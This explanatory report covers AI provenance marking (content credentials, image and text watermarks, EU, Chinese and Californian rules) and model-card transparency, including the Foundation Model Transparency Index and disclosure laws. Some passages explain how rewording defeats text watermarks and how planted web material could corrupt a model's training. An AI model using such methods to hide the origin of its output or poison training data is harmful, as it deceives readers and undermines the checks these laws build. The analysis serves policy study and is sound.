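Files uploaded straight from a generator are an easy case, since 15 of the 17 in the September test still had a machine-readable mark. For a harder case, the researchers searched for recent posts using words such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", checked 400 of them by hand and identified 43 deepfakes. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a label from the platform. Some of the 43 may have come from tools that add no marks, and others may have lost their marks through editing or deliberate removal. The sample is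 small, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports an even lower rate, with visible labels on 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation it identified.

*X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X was testing an automated way to detect and tag AI posts in November 2026. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Instagram's December penalties for unlabelled realistic AI content also apply on Facebook. The penalties should encourage ordinary creators to label their work. But Meta can penalise only what it detects, so people who intend to deceive now have another reason to remove the marks before posting.

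### The case against keeping every record

Some people have good reasons to want a file's history to disappear. A credential can record who took a picture, where, when and with which device. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by the research group World Privacy Forum, found that users can redact some of this information but not all. C2PA's study of possible harms, which the review quotes, acknowledges that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases and that governments could abuse the system.

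The human rights group WITNESS, which generally supports AI transparency rules, imagined a documentary filmmaker who wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously to investigative reporters. In the example, retold in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026), her distributors require her to use editing software that writes Content Credentials. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. Her footage contains no AI, but the system might still reveal who she is.

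C2PA responds that credentials are optional and that creators should control what goes into them. The filmmaker's case shows how a business partner can make them compulsory in practice. Widespread adoption could have a similar effect. World Privacy Forum points out that software or people can trust a file less if it lacks a credential. If most news photographs carried one, an editor might start to doubt those that did not, including pictures from people who had removed the credential for their own safety.

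Viewers can also draw the opposite wrong conclusion from a missing mark. Some research cited by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues suggests that when AI labels are common, people become more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label.

The privacy objection is strongest for photographs and film of real events. A credential that records only that an AI model made a picture need not identify the person who requested it. A platform could therefore keep the statement about AI and delete personal details, but it would have to sign a new record. Deleting the whole credential is simpler and also protects people who film real events.

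### Does adding a watermark remove the dependence on platforms?

In May 2026 OpenAI began adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex or its API, which already carried a credential. OpenAI said the watermark is more likely to survive uploads and screenshots, while the credential's metadata can hold more detail about where the image came from. It extended the watermark to audio in July.

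OpenAI also made checking easier by choosing a rival's watermark, because one detector can recognise marked images from both companies. Adopting it early probably put OpenAI at little disadvantage, since Google was already marking its own images and the EU's marking obligation was due to apply that August.

OpenAI also opened a public tool that looks for both marks in an uploaded image. This was a change from 2025, when The Washington Post found that OpenAI and Google both kept their detectors from the public. If the tool finds neither mark, it gives no firm answer, because somebody may have removed them.

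C2PA can join the two methods more closely by putting an identifier in the watermark and a copy of the credential in an online store. If a platform strips the credential from the file, a checking tool can read the identifier from the pixels and use it to fetch the copy. If there is no watermark, the tool can search with a fingerprint, a code computed from the picture's appearance. A fingerprint search finds near matches as well as exact ones, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

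This means platforms don't need to preserve the metadata, but somebody has to run and pay for the store. C2PA leaves privacy policy to each store's operator, and its members are still discussing how a checking tool should find the right store. Recovery also makes the filmmaker's position worse, because she could wipe the metadata from her footage and still leave a watermark that leads back to her record.

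In the September test, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the pictures they had posted and found that the platforms had removed most of the original marks, but OpenAI's and Google's tools could still detect their own watermarks. A suspicious viewer could therefore save such a picture and check it without the platform's help.

The ChatGPT image in the test had both a valid credential and a SynthID watermark when the researchers posted it on TikTok. TikTok did not label it, so a viewer scrolling past would not have known there was anything to check. Two months earlier, TikTok had announced that it was joining C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). TikTok also names C2PA metadata as one of the signals it uses to detect AI content.

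Suppose the 600 marked images in the invented chain of 1,000 also carry a watermark that survives editing 95% of the time and uploading 95% of the time. About 542 would then reach the platform's users with a readable mark, compared with 168 without the watermark. If apps check for the watermark and label half of these images, and half of viewers notice the label, 135 images would have an informed viewer instead of 42. If the apps don't check and 1% of viewers use a detector themselves, the number would be about five.

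Watermarks have technical limits too. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that detection errors increase if companies watermark the same file too many times, which could become a problem as more tools add their own watermarks. Public detectors are not yet reliable either. In August 2026, Indicator fooled all but one of those it found. Better engineering could reduce these errors, but it would not give TikTok a reason to run the check.

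## What changed when the law required AI content to be marked?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies that make AI systems to mark what those systems generate. Over the next four months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all announced text watermarks. OpenAI had had a watermark ready since about 2023 but had not added it to ChatGPT. Article 50 does not require platforms such as TikTok to look for the marks.

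### Who must mark and who must label

Article 50 divides the duty to identify AI content between providers and deployers. Providers, which develop generative AI systems and put them on the market, must mark the audio, images, video and text their systems generate so that a machine can detect them as artificial (Article 50(2)). Deployers, which are organisations that use such systems in their work, must tell people when they publish a deepfake (Article 50(4)). The European Commission describes a deepfake as an image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If a charity generates a realistic picture of a politician, the maker of the image generator must supply the hidden mark and the charity must add the visible label.

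Deployers must also label AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-drafted report without a label if an editor checks it first. The Act does not count people using AI for private purposes as deployers, so somebody who makes a deepfake and sends it to friends does not have to label it. The marking obligation does not apply to tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input.

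Providers' marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The law needs some qualifier because no watermark survives every rewrite, but it sets no minimum detection rate. A provider whose detector misses most edited text can argue that nobody has a better method, and a regulator would need its own technical evidence to refute this.

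Providers that do not mark their output face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 of the Act caps the fine at the lower of the two amounts, so an app company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. The audit of 50 image generators found marks least often on apps built on somebody else's model. Many of these apps are small, so the threat of a fine is probably weakest for this group.

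The Commission announced the final Code of Practice, which explains how to comply, on 10 June 2026, leaving companies less than eight weeks to apply it before the duty began (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). Systems launched from 2 August had to mark their output immediately, but those already on the EU market had until 2 December under the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The same law postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright*.

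### Why does the Code ask for layers of marking?

Companies must comply with Article 50, but signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can rely on the Code's measures to demonstrate compliance throughout the EU. A company that uses another method has to show that it is adequate, and the market surveillance authorities of different countries will each assess it separately. Signing is therefore attractive even to a company that dislikes some of the measures.

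About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission listed 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Not all of the 103 run an AI generator, because companies that sell marking and detection tools can also sign it.

The Code calls for layers of marking because each kind of mark fails in different circumstances. Suppose a picture's metadata survives 30% of uploads and its watermark survives 90%. If the failures are independent, only 7% of pictures lose both. Adding metadata to the watermark raises the detection rate only from 90% to 93%, so its main value here is the extra detail it can hold. The 7% applies only to accidental losses, because somebody who wants to hide a picture's origin will try to remove both marks.

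For text, the second layer helps less. In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a China Science Daily report on OpenAI's watermark, Fan (2026) points out that metadata survives when somebody rewrites the text inside a file but is easily lost when the file is copied or converted. A watermark survives copying but can be lost when the text is rewritten, so if somebody pastes a paragraph into an email, only the watermark can identify it.

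The Code requires marks only on generated text longer than 200 tokens, about 150 words, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. The threshold makes engineering sense because the signal is weak in short passages, but it also exempts many product reviews and social media posts, where two sentences of fake text can do harm.

### Anthropic marks everywhere, OpenAI only in the EU

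Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced on 14 August that future Claude models would use a version of Google's SynthID-Text. The company cited the AI Act as its reason, but applied the watermark worldwide because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region".

Anthropic has since added watermarks to older models, according to its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The watermark may be unreliable on several of them if a developer changes the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. The watermark also appears in text from Claude models that customers reach through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A small company that builds an app on Claude therefore passes on marked text without doing anything. This is close to Weinberg's idea of a good fix, in which one decision replaces thousands, though it does not help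 with apps built on a model without a watermark.

Some users objected strongly. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, called the watermark "a perversion of writing" in the title of one post and defended his view in another, *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff describes a similar worry, that the model will sometimes choose a less precise word because the watermark favours it.

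A watermark can make a model choose a less likely word at a particular point in a text. But a model without a watermark also does this some of the time, and SynthID-Text leaves the average probabilities unchanged. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, though it gives no figures. Google's comparison of 20 million Gemini responses supports this finding. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts also rejected the claim that watermarks degrade AI writing.

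Even so, customers who wrongly believe that a watermark spoils the prose may leave. The complaints are therefore some evidence of a first-mover penalty, although blog posts cannot show how large it is.

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The post described text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere, text from those products would stay unmarked by default. Business customers using certain models through OpenAI's API could turn the watermark on in any country, but it would be off by default.

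The adoption condition suggests why OpenAI might limit the launch by region. In the invented market with two chatbots, each firm was better off by 7 if it left its text unmarked, whatever its rival did. An expected fine above 7 makes marking the better choice for both firms. Each then earns 3, compared with 0 when neither marked, so a firm might welcome a rule that also binds its rival. The EU now has such a rule, and most other places do not. OpenAI's stated reason was that a regional launch left "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", and both reasons may have contributed.

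### How well does OpenAI's watermark work?

TextGrain, like Google's watermark, uses a secret key to favour some words while leaving their average probabilities unchanged. Li Xiang, first author of the textGrain paper, gave Fan the example of a model that is equally likely to choose "warm" or "cold". Half the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%.

A stronger push would be easier to detect, but it would leave the model less freedom. In some earlier schemes, including Aaronson's, the key and the preceding words fully determine the next word, so a user who asks the same question again may get the same answer. TextGrain measures the lost freedom as entropy and keeps the loss within a set limit. An even choice between two words has 1 bit of entropy, a 70/30 choice has 0.88 and a 90/10 choice has 0.47. The push in Li's example, from an even choice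 to 70/30, therefore removes 0.12 bits.

OpenAI set its detector to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages. In unedited writing about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. It therefore missed about one passage in five at 200 tokens, the length at which the Code begins to require a mark. Detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where there is less choice of words.

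OpenAI also tested what happens when somebody replaces words with synonyms. The results, which Fan reports, are for passages of 400 tokens.

| Words replaced with synonyms | Share of marked passages detected |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of this length, 100 of which came from ChatGPT with a watermark. If the students submitted those 100 unchanged, the detector would flag 92 of them and about nine of the 900 human-written essays, so 91% of the flagged essays would be from ChatGPT. If the students first replaced a quarter of the words, the detector would flag only 17 of the 100 and still about nine human-written essays, so the share would fall to 65%. Li thinks the watermark is mainly useful against people who paste in AI text unchanged.

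Mistral, a French AI company, published its own text watermark on 2 December, the day the grace period ended. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91% to 95%, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked text, a tenth of OpenAI's false alarm rate. The two companies tested different passages, so these figures don't show which method is better.

### Who may use the detectors?

OpenAI opens its text detector only to researchers and expert organisations whose applications it approves. The detector reports whether it has found an OpenAI watermark and does not identify the user. Anthropic accepts applications from a wider range of groups, including regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. It also admits some businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the Act.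 Both companies let the public check files for their marks, but a member of the public who receives a suspicious letter cannot check its text.

OpenAI cited the risk of false alarms and missed watermarks. Li gave Fan another reason: an attacker with unlimited access could keep rewording a passage until the detector no longer recognised it. Limiting the number of checks would slow this down and might allow somewhat wider access, but it would not stop readers from treating a positive result as proof of cheating.

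Each company's detector also finds only that company's watermark, because the keys and methods differ. A teacher checking for five chatbots would need five detectors. If each wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly flag about 4.9%. A shared detector could keep that overall rate lower. The Act's interoperability requirement seems to call for something like this, but companies would have to share their keys or let a common service query their detectors.

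### What do China and California require?

China and California have marking laws too, and both give platforms duties that Article 50 does not.

| | EU, Article 50 | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Content that needs a hidden mark | Images, audio, video and text | Files containing any of these | Images, audio and video |
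| Who adds a visible label | Deployers, for deepfakes and some text | AI providers and platforms | Users, if they choose to |
| What platforms must do | Nothing under this article | Check files for marks and label them | Read and display marks from January 2027 |

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content require AI providers to put a hidden label in a file's metadata. According to Fan, this label must record details including that the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code and a content number. Providers must also add a visible label to content that could mislead the public. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and show a visible label if they find a hidden one. If they find no hidden label but detect other signs of AI, they must label the content as suspected AI.

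In September 2026, TikTok did not label a ChatGPT picture that carried both a credential and a watermark. A legal duty like China's would have covered that failure. It would help less when someone copies text out of its file, because the Chinese rules require metadata and only encourage watermarks.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden marks in images, audio and video, offer the public a free detector, and let users add a visible label. The Act doesn't cover text, so it doesn't require OpenAI or Anthropic to open their text detectors. The penalty is $5,000 a day for each violation, so a company would owe about $1.8 million for going a year without a detector. A large AI company could easily pay this, which may partly explain why Indicator found no dedicated public detector at seven of the thirteen companies it examined.

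In 2025 California's legislature extended the law to large platforms, starting on 1 January 2027. Platforms will have to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, in practice mainly Content Credentials, and show users what they find. They must also not knowingly remove that data, as far as technically feasible. These duties cover ordinary photographs as well as AI images, and they address the platform stage, where Content Credentials are weakest.

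The EU deals with platforms mainly through a separate law, the Digital Services Act. That law lists prominent deepfake labels among the measures that very large platforms may take to reduce serious risks. This gives the Commission some leverage, but it is looser than requiring platforms to check each file for marks.

### Who checks that companies comply?

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50 for most companies. Member states had to name these authorities by August 2025, but a named authority may still lack staff who can test a watermark. The Act also gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. For companies that signed the Code, enforcement will focus on whether they follow it, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

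A fine by early December 2026 would have been surprising, because the duty had applied to new systems for only four months and to older ones for three days, and investigations usually take longer. If authorities had imposed no large penalty by then, that would be little evidence of how strictly they will act.

An authority could check a provider without spending much. It could generate 1,000 long passages with the company's chatbot, mix them with text written by people and run them all through the company's detector. It would have to generate the passages itself, because an unmarked text found online might be too short, heavily edited or written by another model. The test would show whether the company marks its output and how often the detector makes mistakes. It would be harder to decide whether a detection rate of 80% is enough, because Article 50 sets no minimum.

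That gap is central to *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025), which argues that watermarks risk becoming symbolic compliance. Companies and governments could then point to a safeguard without making anybody more accountable. To prevent this, the paper calls for technical standards, independent audits and enforcement.

The text watermarks give this argument some support. OpenAI and Mistral used different false alarm rates and different tests, while Anthropic's two explanations contain no detection rates. An outside researcher who wants to compare the watermarks needs each company's permission to use its detector, so each company has some control over who evaluates its watermark.

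Companies' response so far has been more than symbolic. Anthropic changed how its models choose words and put up with users' complaints about it. After years of delay, OpenAI committed to marking ChatGPT's text in the EU. The marking of images may have improved as well. In the 2025 audit by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, only 38% of 50 image generators used a machine-readable mark. In the September 2026 test by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 15 of 17 files from ten AI tools had one. The later test was much smaller and used a different set of tools, so it cannot show how much of the difference is due to the law.

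The law explains the text watermarks much better than advances in technology do. Anthropic and OpenAI both cited it, and OpenAI limited its default watermark to places where the law applies. Better technology may have made the decision easier, but it cannot explain why ChatGPT would mark text for a user in Paris but not for one in New York.

### Do viewers know more than before?

There is evidence that companies mark more text, but not that readers can tell when text is marked. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, points out that most people have no way to test for Claude's watermark. Ball calls the general pattern "Machine-Only Transparency" and gives the example of a friend who gets an AI image in a group chat. The provider may have marked the image as Article 50(2) requires, but the friend cannot see the mark.

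Article 50(4) requires a company that publishes a deepfake to label it, so its audience should not need a detector. But this doesn't protect the friend in the group chat if the sender made the image privately, or anyone who receives a fake from a person who ignores the law. In those cases, the hidden mark is useful only if the chat app reads it and displays a label.

Even if everybody could read a text watermark, it would give most readers less information than they want. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout, because the model chooses every word. If a Spanish scientist writes an article without AI and asks Claude to translate it into English, the translation is marked, though the ideas and argument are hers. A reader who saw only an "AI" label might trust the article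 less for no good reason.

To find out whether Article 50 informs people better, researchers would have to measure what people believe about the content they see. They could show people in the EU a mix of real and AI-generated posts, with whatever labels the platforms had given them, and ask which were AI-generated. Running the test in both the EU and California, before and after California's platform duties begin, would help separate the effect of hidden marks from that of visible labels.

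## Why did model cards spread while disclosure stayed thin?

A model card describes a model's uses, test results and limits. Unlike a watermark, it does not change the product, and a developer can write a basic one in under an hour. The idea spread quickly, but many developers filled in only the parts that were easy to disclose.

### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that machine learning models come with documentation similar to the datasheets for electronic components. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. At the time, people often learned of a model's weaknesses only after it had failed them. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned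 women.

The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The quantitative section should give results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as older women. The paper includes a sample card for a smile-detection model. When the model judged that someone was smiling, it was wrong more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

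The two cards below are invented. They describe the same model, which looks for skin cancer in photographs of moles.

| Section | Informative card | Evasive card |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Helps skin specialists decide which patients to see first. Not for use at home. | Supports better skin health in many settings. |
| Evaluation data | Photographs from three hospitals that supplied no training data, including 400 cancers | A large and varied set of images |
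| Results | Misses 5% of cancers on light skin (18 of 360) and 25% on dark skin (10 of 40). Wrongly flags 8% of harmless moles. | Detects 93% of cancers. |
| Caveats | The figure for dark skin rests on only 40 cancers and could be well off. | Performance may vary. |

Everything in the evasive card is true. The model missed 28 of the 400 cancers, so it did detect 93% of them. But a clinic reading the card would not learn that the model misses one in four cancers on dark skin, or how many healthy patients it flags. The second figure matters because a model that flagged every mole would detect 100% of cancers.

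Mitchell and her co-authors suggested that developers might have an incentive to give details, because these help users choose the best model for their purpose. Economists have a stronger version of this argument, called unravelling. Suppose three firms sell models that miss 5%, 10% and 15% of cancers, and buyers know these figures but not which model each belongs to. Buyers will assume that an undisclosed model misses about 10%, so the firm with the best model gains by publishing. The remaining two models average 12.5%, so the firm whose model misses 10% publishes too. Buyers can then infer that the last model misses 15%, even if its firm publishes nothing.

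Unravelling works only if buyers notice when information is missing, assume the worst, and can trust the figures firms publish. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", and recommended outside audits alongside the cards. They also accepted that a company might keep its training data private.

### What developers wrote on Hugging Face

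Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, adopted model cards and published guidelines for them. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to identify each card's sections.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
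|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Developers already know how they trained a model, so the training section takes little effort. An evaluation may require new tests, and a list of limitations may put users off. Few cards have an environmental section, and software that builds models automatically wrote 542 of those 639 sections, so in most cases nobody had to decide to disclose anything.

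The researchers also tested whether a good card attracts users. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. The team compared the models' downloads over the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with an uncertainty range of 11% to 47%. Downloads of the 26 models in the other batch rose by 2%, the same as in the comparison group.

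Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is not very convincing, because the batches went up only a week apart, the holiday fell within three weeks of both, and the comparison models went through it too. So it is still unclear from the experiment whether developers gain users by writing a better card. The experiment does show that writing a card takes little time when somebody already has the information, though forty minutes would not be enough to test a model on separate groups of people.

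A newer but much smaller count points to a similar imbalance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why the model produces its answers. The 2022 count used a different sample and method, so comparing the two cannot show whether cards have improved.

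### Scoring companies on 100 indicators

Hugging Face hosts everything from student projects to commercial models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers the large companies. Foundation models are general models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, that developers use to build other products.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point, such as whether the company discloses how much computing power it used for the final training run. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed in 89% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

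A company earns points on the index for disclosing information, so one that publishes poor safety results can outscore one that keeps good results private. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, therefore doesn't show that its models are safer than others. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second with 72. Most companies scored between 26 and 46, while Mistral scored 18 and both xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

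The table shows the share of available points on six topics, on average and for three of the companies.

| Topic | Average | IBM | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| How people use the model | 25% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Computing power used to build it | 26% | 100% | 0% | 11% |
| Risks | 32% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 37% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
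| Rules for users | 69% | 80% | 60% | 60% |

Companies are more open where openness helps them. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, which serve as advertising, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

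The three top-scoring companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues think this gives them a stronger incentive to disclose, since a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and may ask where the training data came from. In the adoption condition, B is larger for a company with customers like these. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39, so the type of customer doesn't fully explain the scores.

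### Did companies become more secretive?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, mostly because of a change in the companies the index covered. The nine companies in both editions fell only from an average of about 55 to 49. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

The researchers also made the test harder. They kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Previously, a company could earn a point with a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

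Even so, some of the decline was real. Large gains by IBM and Writer partly hid it, but the average score of the other seven companies assessed in both years fell from about 54 to 39. Some companies stopped disclosing facts they had previously disclosed. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but did not name one in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data.

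Much of the earlier rise, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, came from companies answering the researchers' questions. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

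Outside pressure can evidently produce disclosure when somebody asks precise questions and publishes the answers side by side, but it depends on companies agreeing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. One company said it was too busy. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and they received no score, so refusing probably did them little harm.

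Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all received scores in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that large AI companies like these want to avoid finishing at the bottom but have little to gain from reaching the top.

### Long cards, late cards and missing cards

The documents companies now publish for their most advanced models, known as frontier models, are often called system cards and are far longer than the original one or two pages. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards, covers 28 models from nine companies and lists the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. The extra length gives specialists more test results to examine, but it does not guarantee that a company has covered every topic. OpenAI published a system card for its o3 model and still scored zero for basic information about the model in the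 2025 index.

Several companies have also released important models before their documentation was ready, or without it. Google was so late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card and said it had tested the model internally, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. The card is dated 20 August, over a month after the launch. A late card still helps researchers, but by then customers have started using the model, and nobody outside the company has had the chance to object before release.

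A less obvious gap in disclosure appeared in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the first model. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Pro had no card, although it was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. A later edit added that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked safety cards since at least o3-pro.

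OpenAI may have run safety tests on Pro without publishing them, despite the missing card. The company could also argue that Pro is the same model with more computing time for each answer. But extra computing time can make a model more capable, including at dangerous tasks, so test results for the ordinary version may understate Pro's risks.

### Which reasons for secrecy are sound?

Companies most readily cite competition as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic told the index that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google argued that figures for computing power and model size, combined with details of the architecture and training data, could help rivals work out its methods.

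This argument is fair for the full combination but weaker for a single total. IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build and broke the sum down by stage. But Granite is a small model, so IBM had less to lose than a frontier company. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the leading companies could publish the computing power behind each model right away. A rule that applied to everyone would remove the penalty for going first, though the company with the best methods would still give away more than its rivals.

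Fear of lawsuits gives companies a strong reason to disclose little, but it is a poor reason from the public's point of view. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and other developers face similar claims. A detailed list of training data could help the people suing them, and published risk results could help someone who was harmed show that the company knew of the danger. A court would need these facts, so keeping them private protects the company at the expense of people with a valid claim. Secrecy also spares honest companies the cost of weak lawsuits, but that is a better argument for changing the rules on lawsuits than for withholding the information.

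Security can justify withholding some details. If attackers knew exactly which websites a company collects text from, they could plant material there to corrupt the next model, a risk that Google raised with the index. The case for withholding instructions for bypassing a safeguard is even clearer. But neither concern applies to a broad summary of the data or to the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their models from theft, so they evidently thought they could describe security measures without undermining them.

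None of these reasons explains why so many small developers left the limitations section blank on Hugging Face, since most had no valuable secret and were unlikely to be sued. More likely, nobody asked for the information, and finding it would have taken work.

### What the law now requires

Three laws have turned parts of the model card into a legal duty.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
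|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the public receives | A summary of the training data | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Largely the same as in California |
| What officials receive | Technical documents on request, and reports of serious incidents with the riskiest models | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
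| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models require companies to give more information to regulators than to the public. The main exception is the public summary of training data. The AI Office's template for it covers the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, not a full list. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025. Wan and colleagues expected the summary requirement to raise scores on training data, the topic on which companies had disclosed least in every edition of the index.

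SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risk. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card. The company may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires a high-level summary of training data.

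SB 53 also covers substantially modified versions of existing frontier models. Whether it required a report on GPT-5.4 Pro depends on whether Pro counts as a new model, a substantial modification or just the existing model run with more computing time. If extra computing time does not count as a substantial modification, a company could comply by documenting a weaker version of what it sells.

### Who checks that a disclosure is true?

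Anyone can tell when a company hasn't published a model card, but it takes access to the company's tests to tell that a published card left out a bad result. In the adoption condition, p is therefore high for a company that publishes nothing and close to zero for one that publishes selectively. This helps explain why companies adopted model cards more readily than the openness the cards were meant to bring.

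SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can sue companies that make them. The law does not require an independent audit, so the attorney general would probably depend on an employee coming forward, and the law protects certain employees who do. A $1 million fine may be small compared with the sales a company would lose by publishing an alarming result. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the RAISE Act.

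The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and run its own evaluation. Fines can reach billions of euros for the largest companies. The office still needs enough skilled staff to use those powers on models that change every few months. Some companies also let outside assessors examine their risk claims.

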